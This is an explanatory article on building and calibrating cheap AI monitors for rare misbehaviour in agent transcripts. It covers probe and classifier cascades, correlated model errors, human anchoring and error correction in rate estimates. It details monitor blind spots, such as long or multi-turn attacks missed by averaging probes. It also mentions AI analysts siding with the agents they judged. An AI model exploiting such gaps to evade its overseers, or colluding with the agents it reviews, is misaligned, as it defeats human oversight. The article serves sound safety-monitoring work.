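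The possible savings also varied widely. With the Qwen models, LOTUS, the system that saved the most on average, handled 98% of a set of video-game reviews without the larger model when the task was just to judge whether a review was positive. It handled only 17% of a set of film scripts that way. The scripts averaged 23,000 words, and the question was whether the protagonist makes a critical decision based on false information. Spotting deception in an agent's log seems more like the film-script task.

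Hou and colleagues set all four systems a target of 95% accuracy, meaning agreement with the larger model. That is a poor target for rare behaviour, because a filter that discarded everything would meet it. They saw a milder form of this problem when they varied the share of positive documents. When 10% of documents were positive, F1 scores differed by more than 20 points between systems with the same accuracy target, but when 90% were positive, the scores differed by less than 3 points. An overseer should set a target for sensitivity instead.

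Setting up the pipeline also costs money. In one of the four systems, an AI agent invents easier questions for the early stages, and this setup cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as giving every document to the larger model. An overseer who used the same filter for months could spread that cost over far more text, as long as the thresholds stayed valid.

### Anthropic's comparison of cheap monitors

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wanted to know how cheap the first stage could be. They trained monitors of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family to recognise prompts that sought information about biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. The four smaller models cost roughly 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run as the largest.

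Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried activation probes, which add almost no computation. The best design scored every token, kept a running average of the scores and used its highest value. It performed somewhere between the 2% and the 9% model. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest model, because a short dangerous passage in a long prompt hardly changes the average. Retraining only the last layer of the largest model worked about as well as the 25% model. The researchers assumed that the probe uses 0.1% as much computation and the single layer 4.25%, but these figures are only illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the models' architecture secret.

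The two-stage tests always used the largest model as the reviewer and varied the share of prompts that reached it. Using either the running-average probe or the single layer as the filter could cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance. When the total had to stay below 5% of the largest model's cost, the probe was the best filter. This makes sense because every prompt incurs the first-stage cost, so a pipeline that starts with the 9% model always costs at least that much, however few prompts it passes on.

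The two stages together sometimes did slightly better than the largest model alone. This is surprising, since the filter was weaker and could only remove prompts before the reviewer saw them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think it happened because the two models made different mistakes. With a low enough threshold, the filter removes many harmless prompts that the reviewer would have flagged and very few harmful ones that the reviewer would have caught.

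In the running example, when the filter flags 20% of harmless transcripts, the pipeline confirms 883 true cases with 1,998 false alarms. The reviewer alone could match that number of false alarms by raising its threshold, but under the same bell-curve assumption it would then catch only about 767 cases. The pipeline's advantage depends on the two stages making independent errors, and it would shrink or disappear if both wrongly flagged the same harmless transcripts.

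Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested all of this on a fixed collection of prompts, some of which came from people attacking other classifiers. Such a test can overstate how well a filter catches text written specifically to evade it. In a pipeline, the reviewer can't correct those misses because it never sees them.

### A probe in front of a classifier

In January 2026, Anthropic described a later system that it had also tested with human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of stopping Claude from giving dangerous answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows how much compute each uses relative to the oldest system, which is set at 100.

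| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious failures found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

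In the last system, a probe scores Claude's internal state during every exchange. If the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, so the probe still affects the result after the classifier has reviewed the exchange. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe adds new information.

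Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, all of which it would have refused if it had worked alone at that threshold. The whole system would have refused 0.05% of the traffic, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that the first stage can raise more false alarms because it only escalates an exchange and doesn't refuse it.

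The cost formula accounts for most of the saving between the last two rows. In the third system, the small classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes on about 10% of the traffic. The two stages together therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as the larger classifier alone, and the first stage makes up 77% of that. Replacing the small classifier with a nearly free probe that passes on 5.5% of the traffic lowers the total to about 0.055. This is an eightfold saving, the same as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

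The reported saving over the single classifier in the second row is about 40-fold. Roughly a factor of three comes from a more efficient version of that classifier rather than from filtering. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence that it also catches more attacks is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the last system and found one serious failure, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. With so few failures in any row, chance could account for much of the difference. The 0.05% is a false-alarm rate only if all the refused requests were harmless, and it doesn't measure harmful exchanges in the 94.5% of traffic that the probe let through.

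### Letting the probe decide the clear cases

Google DeepMind uses the first stage differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the two-stage version, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and a language model decides only the cases in between. Fanshawe and colleagues list a similar medical rule, "believe the extreme", under which only patients with an unclear first result get a second test.

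The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. That is less than expected, since sending 8% of prompts should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. Perhaps the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average, and an appendix also gives the share as about 3%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the improvement in accuracy could be due to chance, but the saving is too large for that.

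The results for each classifier alone show what kinds of text an overseer should worry about.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% |
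| Probe that averages over the prompt | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |

Flash-Lite, the cheapest of the language models, was only slightly worse than Flash on short attacks but missed more than half of the long ones. The averaging probe missed nearly all the long attacks, for the same reason as Anthropic's probe. The selected probe avoids this problem by scoring ten-token windows and keeping the highest score. Using the highest score can multiply false alarms on long prompts, as judging a log chunk by chunk does. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

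The best choice also depends on how an overseer weighs the two kinds of error. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On that measure, Flash's error was 2.04% and the selected probe's was 2.64%. When they cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth of what it had been and reset the probe's threshold, the probe did better, with an error of 0.88% compared with 1.32% for Flash. But at the new threshold the probe missed 17% of short attacks, about twice as many as before.

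Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger and more expensive reviewer, gave worse results than Flash at every level of spending, and on its own it missed 16% of short attacks. Kramár and colleagues also found that, past a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error. Similarly, Anthropic's largest model sometimes did better behind a filter than on its own.

DeepMind's upper threshold suits a system that has to answer users quickly, but it leaves the probe's most confident false alarms uncorrected. An overseer looking for rare misbehaviour in agents' transcripts has less reason to accept those errors. If the filter flagged only the highest-scoring 0.1% of the million transcripts in the running example, Fable could read all 1,000 for about $20.

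## Do extra coders or human reviewers remove the errors?

An overseer who distrusts one cheap model could have three of them code every transcript and use the majority label, or have people check the labels. How much either helps depends on whether the extra coders make different mistakes from the first one.

### When voting works

Suppose three models each flag 80% of true cases, and a transcript counts as flagged when at least two of them flag it. If their errors are independent, all three flag a true case 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two flag it 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time. Majority voting therefore catches about 90% of true cases.

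Suppose each of the three models misses 20% of true cases, including 15% that all three miss, perhaps because none of them recognises a certain kind of deception. A majority vote then catches only about 84% of true cases. Flagging a transcript if any of the three models does would catch 99% if their errors were independent, but only 85% here.

Sending split votes to a stronger reviewer wouldn't help much either. The majority misses about 158 of 1,000 true cases, and the vote is split in only eight of those, with one model labeling the case correctly. In the other 150, every model labels the transcript harmless.

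Voting can also reduce false alarms. If three models with the running example's specificity of 95% made independent errors, a majority vote would wrongly flag about 7,200 harmless transcripts, compared with 49,950 for a single model. But their errors may be correlated, because some harmless transcripts, such as those containing a user's crime novel, may be hard for all three to classify correctly.

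The easiest way to get more votes is to run one model several times. Taking the majority vote averages out random variation but leaves the model's systematic error in place. If a model flags a particular deceptive transcript in 30% of runs, a majority of seven runs has only a 13% chance of catching it. For a transcript that the model flags in 70% of runs, the majority vote raises the chance from 70% to 87%.

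### How far models share their mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

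This measure doesn't work for yes/no labels, because two coders who are both wrong must have given the same label. The relevant measure is then how often both are wrong about the same text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similarity measure called CAPA. For plain yes/no labels, it works like Cohen's kappa but compares whether the models are right or wrong on each text instead of which labels they give. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of texts. If the actual share is 94%, their CAPA score is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67, and they are both wrong on 7% of texts instead of 1%.

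Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. The graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the leniency, but it may help explain why METR's AI analysts sided with the agents.

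Two later papers measure what this does to a panel of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of coders = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of coders and r the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent coders. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6.

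The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the texts. Kohli estimates that it would have been right on about 94% if the models' errors were independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 texts, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. The best single model scored 71.8%, almost as much as the panel. But an overseer can't tell which model is best without trusted labels, and the panel scored 4.5 points higher than its average member.

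In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two chatbot responses, using one general dataset and one about safety. The table compares the average accuracy of the models in each panel with the accuracy of their majority vote.

| Panel | General: average → majority | Safety: average → majority |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five small open models | 66% → 70.5% | 65% → 69.0% |
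| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% → 93.3% | 71% → 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% → 90.0% | 68% → 67.3% |
| All eleven models | 78% → 91.5% | 67% → 71.3% |

On the general dataset, the errors of strong models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among the Gemini models. Using models from several companies therefore did little to prevent shared errors. The correlation between a strong model and a small one was only 0.07, so adding a small model can help because its mistakes are different. But small models also make more mistakes, which may be why adding them to the panel of six helped only a little on the general dataset. They helped more on the safety dataset, but with 300 comparisons that gain could be partly chance.

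Some of the overlap among strong models may come from wrong reference labels. Suppose two models are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors, but 4% of the reference labels are wrong. Both models will usually give the right answer on those items, and the researcher will record a shared error. The wrong labels alone would produce a correlation of about 0.40 between the models' recorded errors and lower their apparent accuracy to 91%. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and saw little change in the correlation, but they tested small models that were right only about 63% of the time, and a few wrong labels matter much less at that accuracy. Wrong labels could also explain part of the trend towards more similar mistakes in more capable models. This possibility doesn't help the overseer much, because nobody has shown that wrong labels explain all of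 the overlap.

### Weighting the votes

A plain vote gives a careless coder as much weight as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates each coder's error rates without any trusted labels:

1. Take the majority label for each text as the provisional truth.
2. Compare each coder with the provisional labels to estimate its sensitivity and specificity, and estimate the prevalence.
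3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each text is a true case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the odds that a text is a true case by sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for each coder that flags it. With the running example's rates, this factor is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Two flags therefore multiply the odds by 324, which is correct if the coders' errors are independent. If the second coder is effectively a copy of the first, its flag adds no information, but the formula still multiplies the odds by 18 a second time.

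Shared errors also distort the estimated error rates. Suppose that half of 1,000 transcripts are true cases and that models A and B mislabel the same 200. Model C mislabels only 100, independently of the other two, and each model's errors are split evenly between false positives and false negatives. A and B outvote C whenever it disagrees with them, so their labels are provisionally treated as correct. Dawid–Skene then estimates that A and B are never wrong and that C, which agrees with them on 740 transcripts, is right 74% of the time. The final labels are 80% accurate, while C's own labels are 90% accurate.

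The three sets of labels don't reveal the problem, because they would look the same if A and B were perfect. Checking 100 transcripts against trusted labels would reveal it, since A and B would be wrong on about 20 of them.

In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have had with independent errors, even when the methods had access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues built a tool that uses 100 trusted labels to choose between plain voting and methods that allow for shared errors, and it chose plain voting on all eight new datasets. Better methods may exist, and Kohli cites one that models the correlations and reduces errors by up to 25%. But the reliable way to get more information is to find a coder that makes different errors.

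### Letting someone settle the disagreements

An adjudicator reads the text and the coders' conflicting labels, then decides the final label. In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a model. Three small models extracted opinions from reviews, such as a negative opinion of lobster ravioli based on the word "salty". The best of the three then adjudicated, using a separate prompt tuned on human-labelled examples.

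Adjudication usually raised the F1 score by 0.5 to 4 points over the best single model. The largest gain was 12 points, from 28.4% to 40.5%, on a harder version of the task with restaurant reviews. Part of these gains may come from giving the best model a second look with a new prompt, rather than from the other models' labels.

Whether adjudication helped depended on the model used. On one set of restaurant reviews, Qwen3-14B lowered the score from 63.4% to 61.7%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a much smaller model that reasoned before answering, raised it to 66.5% using the same three sets of labels.

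Negi and colleagues also tried keeping only the opinions that at least two models extracted in identical form. Among the smallest models, on the harder restaurant task, this raised precision from 32% for the best single model to 59%, but lowered sensitivity from 29% to 16%. A filter that required such agreement would miss many of the cases an overseer wants to find.

Extra coders can also use up the savings from cheap models. Three annotations and an adjudication cost 1.7 to 3.6 cents per sentence on rented hardware, or $17,000 to $36,000 for a million sentences. Claude Fable 5.2 could read a million transcripts, each the length of a web page, for $20,000. A faster setup would probably cost less, but an overseer should compare the full cost of the coders and adjudicator with the cost of one strong model.

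A more elaborate system gave much better results on a different kind of task, transcribing French medical directories from 1887 to 1906 (Yi, 2026, *Double Triangle Annotation*). Two models read each page, the system accepted whatever they agreed on, and a person settled the rest. A second pair of models and a second person did the same, and a final reviewer settled the differences between the two results.

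On a test page with about 380 fields, such as names and addresses, the four models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of words wrong. In the first round of human checking, two people corrected 70 and 100 fields, which left error rates of 3.0% and 0.8%. The final reviewer corrected 16 fields, which left a rate of 0.3%.

Two errors survived, both misreadings that models and people shared. In one, a faint accent on the name Douvillé looked like a speck of dirt. Both models in the second pair left it out, so the person checking them saw no disagreement, and the final reviewer missed it too. That reviewer had also been a first-round checker, so the last stage was less independent.

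Yi then used the system on a larger collection of 13,595 fields, after discarding the columns where the models agreed least. A check of 60 fields that the models had agreed on found no errors. By the 3/n rule, this rules out an error rate above about 5%, but the sample is too small to confirm a rate of 0.3%.

The method is also better suited to transcription than to yes/no coding. Two models can misread a name in many different ways, so their errors often show up as disagreements. A yes/no label has only one wrong answer, so two models that are wrong about the same transcript always agree. If two filters like the one in the running example made independent errors, only 10 of the 1,000 true cases would be dismissed by both, but the filters would disagree on about 95,000 transcripts, which somebody would have to review. If half of each filter's misses were shared, at least 50 true cases would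 be dismissed by both.

### Do people correct labels they have already seen?

People tend to stick close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers who labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations, mainly about COVID-19 and vaccination. Some worked without help, while others saw labels a model had suggested. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

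The workers' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% on average without suggestions and by 81–87% with them. The overlap rose even when workers were told that the suggestions came from AI. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but didn't work faster.

An overseer who tested GPT-4 against the assisted labels would greatly overestimate its performance. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Agreement among workers also became misleading, because overlap with GPT-4 on labels that all five had chosen rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Theme counts changed too, with "basing decisions on data" appearing in 19 quotes instead of 4.

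The experiment shows that people who have seen a model's labels can't provide an independent check on that model. Since these categories leave room for interpretation, though, the suggestions may not have made the labels worse.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the correct answers.

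People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the written definitions to find. Oversight codebooks depend on such definitions, so a reviewer may correct an AI's careless slips but miss its misreading of a category.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of reviewers made no clear difference. Reviewers who had to enter the correct figure after rejecting an AI answer rejected fewer answers. Reviewers with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, which matters if an overseer recruits AI enthusiasts as reviewers.

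Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI's answers, so they couldn't separate anchoring from the difficulty of the task. Difficulty clearly played a part. In one table the AI's answer was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people accepted the answer, so they can't simply have been deferring to the AI.

Statisticians had seen the same problem with human coders. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes a check on the 1965 census in which verifiers saw the first coder's label and corrected it if necessary. They reduced errors from 19 to 9 on one easy question. On the harder task of coding people's industry, they reduced errors from 80 to 53, or by about a third. Errors were counted against the majority label of three skilled coders, which may sometimes have been wrong, so the verifiers may have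 done somewhat better than these figures.

### Blind coding

The remedy for anchoring is blind coding, in which reviewers label each text without seeing the model's label or one another's. Statistics Sweden had largely switched to it by 1986. Lyberg reports that blind coding found more errors but cost more and took longer.

In the 2026 study *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, two people independently sorted research papers into 22 categories without seeing the model's labels. Their kappa with each other was 0.62, while the model's kappa with them was between 0.64 and 0.80. Anchoring on the model's labels therefore can't explain why it agreed with them so well.

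Blind coders can still share errors with the model. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people coded survey responses without seeing the model's labels, but the model agreed more with the one who had written its prompt. Blind coders can also share errors with each other. In Lyberg's example, a rule for coding causes of death assigns code 111 unless the record also lists a second illness. Two coders who stop reading after the first half of the rule will outvote one who reads it all.

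A reviewer who receives only flagged transcripts knows what the filter decided, even if the label is hidden. The overseer can mix in unflagged transcripts without saying which are which, but the extra reading may make this practical only for a sample.

Hiding the model's output from reviewers also deprives them of its explanation, which can point them to the one relevant line in a long log. As a compromise, reviewers can record their own label first, then revise it if they wish after seeing the model's label and explanation. If the overseer keeps both sets of labels, the original ones still provide an independent check on the model, and the revised ones can include cases that the reviewers missed at first.

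## How do coding errors distort rates and comparisons?

Errors that remain after voting and review end up in the counts. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new agent misbehaves more often than its old one. Both actually misbehave in 2% of transcripts. A cheap coder catches 80% of the true cases from either agent, but it also wrongly flags 3% of the new agent's transcripts that contain no misbehavior and 1% of the old one's. It therefore flags 4.5% of all the new agent's transcripts and 2.6% of the old one's, and the company concludes that the new agent misbehaves about 75% more often.

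### From the true rate to the measured rate

The coder's flags consist of the true cases it caught and the harmless transcripts it got wrong:

measured rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

For the new agent, this is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 1.60% + 2.94% = 4.54%. For the old one, it is 1.60% + 0.98% = 2.58%. The whole gap comes from differential error, or error whose rate differs between the groups being compared.

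A coder can produce such a gap even if it isn't biased against the new agent. If it wrongly flags one harmless chunk in 1,000, it will wrongly flag about 3% of harmless logs that have 30 chunks and 1% of those that have 10, so an agent can look worse just because it works for longer. A coder might also treat a transcript differently if it names a well-known AI company, since *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that cues about prestige shift the labels models give.

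Coding more transcripts makes the false gap look more certain. With 1,000 transcripts from each agent, the company would find a gap of about 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.6. With 100,000 from each, the interval would narrow to between 1.8 and 2.1, even though the true gap is zero.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, state that when the label is the outcome in a regression, the bias equals the coefficient from regressing the coder's errors on the same explanatory variables. With two groups, the bias is the difference between their average errors. Here the coder overstates the new agent's rate by 2.54 points and the old agent's by 0.58, which creates a false gap of 1.96 points. The coder labels 96.7% of the new agent's transcripts and 98.6% of the old agent's correctly, so high accuracy doesn't rule out a large bias.

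### Equal error rates shrink differences

If the coder's error rates are the same for both agents, the false alarms largely cancel and the comparison points in the right direction. But the difference comes out too small:

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is Youden's J. Suppose one agent misbehaves in 4% of transcripts and another in 2%, and the coder has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% for both. It flags 6.1% of the first agent's transcripts and 4.5% of the second's, so the difference shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.5. The ratio shrinks more, from 2 to about 1.3.

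Coding errors also make changes in rare behaviour very hard to detect. If a new model doubled the prevalence in the running example to 0.2%, the filter's flag rate would rise only from 5.09% to 5.17%. An overseer would need about a million transcripts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, compared with about 23,500 if the coder made no errors. More data would help show which model is worse, but the measured difference would still be smaller than the true one.

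The shrinkage can be far worse when the label is the explanatory variable instead of the outcome. Suppose users complain 30 percentage points more often when an agent has deceived them, and an overseer compares complaint rates between the transcripts the filter flagged and the rest. Only 1.8% of the flagged transcripts contain deception, so the measured difference would be about half a point, provided the filter's errors are unrelated to complaints.

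Bisbee and Spirling (2025) studied this kind of regression in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art* and concluded that a weaker model is often acceptable and that misclassification will rarely overturn a finding. In one of their cases, three OpenAI models labelled social-media posts as offensive or not, and 28% of the posts were offensive. GPT-4 missed 34% of the offensive posts and GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 42%, while both wrongly flagged about 15% of the others. If the errors were unrelated to the outcome, these rates would shrink a true effect of 1 to about 0.50 with GPT-4 and 0.44 with GPT-3.5, so paying for the better model would recover little of the lost effect.

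Bisbee and Spirling's optimism depends on the category being fairly common and on the errors being unrelated to what the researcher is studying. The correction they tested, bias-adjusted least squares, largely removed the shrinkage in simulations that met its assumptions, but it could fail or overshoot when the errors were related to what was being studied. They therefore insist on a sample with trusted labels, though they would accept labels from the strongest available model.

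### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An overseer who knows the coder's error rates can solve the formula for the measured rate to get the prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models:

prevalence = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

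This gives (0.0454 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 2% for the new agent and (0.0258 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 2% for the old one. The false gap disappears because each calculation uses that agent's own error rates.

In practice, the overseer has to estimate the error rates from trusted labels. Suppose the overseer in the running example checks the filter on 1,000 harmless transcripts. The estimate of specificity would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Dividing by J, here 0.85, gives the corrected prevalence a margin of about 1.6 points. The true prevalence is only 0.1%, so the corrected rate could easily be negative.

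The overseer would need trusted labels for about a million harmless transcripts to bring the margin down to 0.05 points. A simple random sample of about 15,000 transcripts with trusted labels would give the same precision without the cheap coder. The correction is therefore a poor way to measure very rare behaviour unless the coder's specificity is extremely high.

The correction also becomes less stable as J gets smaller. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites work in epidemiology showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one.

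Measuring the coder's error rates once and reusing them for every new model saves on expensive trusted labels, but it can make comparisons between models less accurate. If the company measured the error rates only on the old agent, the corrected rate for the new agent would be (0.0454 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 4.5%, compared with 2.0% for the old one. The correction would widen the false gap from 2.0 to 2.5 points.

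Fiedler found a more extreme case using real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with an answer key. Two other models then judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen, according to the answer key.

| Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
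|---|---:|---:|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The raw labels gave the wrong winner, and using shared error rates made the result worse. In both cases the 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong answer looked certain. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval with Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful.

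Mistral Large's J values were warning signs, at only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, barely better than guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's. A mathematics test in the same study had no such clear signs, since J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and the differences between the two models' values were small enough to be chance. The models' true scores were almost equal, yet correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 to 8.9 points, with intervals that excluded zero. An overseer comparing two similar models should therefore check the coder separately on each.

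### How often researchers would draw the wrong conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often errors like these change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 coding tasks from published social science research and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. For each, they ran one regression with the human labels and one with the model's labels, and compared the conclusions.

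The first column of figures below covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those for which they did. The overall risk averages the first column with the sum of the next two.

| Coder | Found a false difference | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
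| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 32% | 5% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

By this measure, the smallest Llama model was hardly better than random labels. Larger models missed and reversed fewer differences, but they found false ones about as often as the smallest model. A false difference could lead an overseer to declare a new model worse when it isn't. Random labels rarely produce false differences, because their errors are unrelated to the groups being compared. The models produced them much more often, which suggests that their errors often are related to the groups.

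Accurate labels gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, the risk of a wrong conclusion was still 50% when the labels had an F1 score of 93%. Agreement among human coders didn't predict the risk, and passing Calderon and colleagues' test for replacing a human annotator didn't guarantee sound conclusions.

The risk was highest for borderline results. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance, the models' labels gave a significant difference almost 70% of the time. Some of these count as errors only because the cut-off is sharp. If the human labels give p = 0.06 and the model's labels give p = 0.04, the two analyses nearly agree, but Baumann and colleagues count the second as a false discovery. A non-significant result also doesn't prove there is no difference. But the overall risk stayed about the same in their checks for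 uncertainty in the human results, and it was high even far from the cut-off.

When model labels and human labels both showed a significant difference in the same direction, the size estimated from the model labels was still off by 41–77% on average. Even with GPT-4o, only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the estimate from the human labels.

These models are old, and newer cheap ones may make fewer errors. But that wouldn't necessarily fix the main problem, which is that the errors differ between groups.

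Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for cases where the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether by accident or on purpose. Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed it in 68% of cases. With only the seven best models, false differences were still possible for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

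An AI company reporting on the safety of its own models could also try several coders and publish the results from the one that made its new model look best, and the choice of any of those coders would seem reasonable on its own. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried. Fang and colleagues advise deciding beforehand how closely the labels must match trusted ones for the planned analysis, which makes it harder to lower the standard afterwards.

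### The choice of judge, prompt and temperature

Even a company with no preferred answer has to choose a coder, and the usual confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty from that choice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much each choice matters. For the safety benchmark AILuminate, three models judged 141 responses to dangerous or sensitive requests, using several prompt wordings and temperatures (the setting for randomness).

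The judges agreed that most responses were safe and differed mainly on borderline ones, such as answers that might or might not count as an adequate refusal. The table breaks down the variance of the average safety score, which is the square of the score's standard error.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---:|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Responses differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
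| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the prompt's wording | 12.4% |
| Wording of the prompt, on average | under 0.5% |

Temperature made a negligible difference. The three sources that involve the judge account for 73% of the variance, so an overseer who tests ten wordings on one judge misses the largest source of uncertainty. Rerunning the same judge would barely help either. These shares come from only 36 prompts and three judges, and other tasks could differ.

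The judge's effect on the score doesn't shrink with the number of transcripts. Ignoring the smaller terms, the variance of a measured rate is:

variance = variance between texts / number of texts + variance between judges / number of judges

If judges' average scores typically differ from their overall mean by 2 points, an overseer who uses one judge has a standard error of at least 2 points, even with a million transcripts. Messing demonstrated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. With one judge and one prompt, intervals meant to contain the target value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons. The target was the average over three judges and five prompts, not the human votes, so the test measures how much the choice of judge matters but not how often the judges are right.

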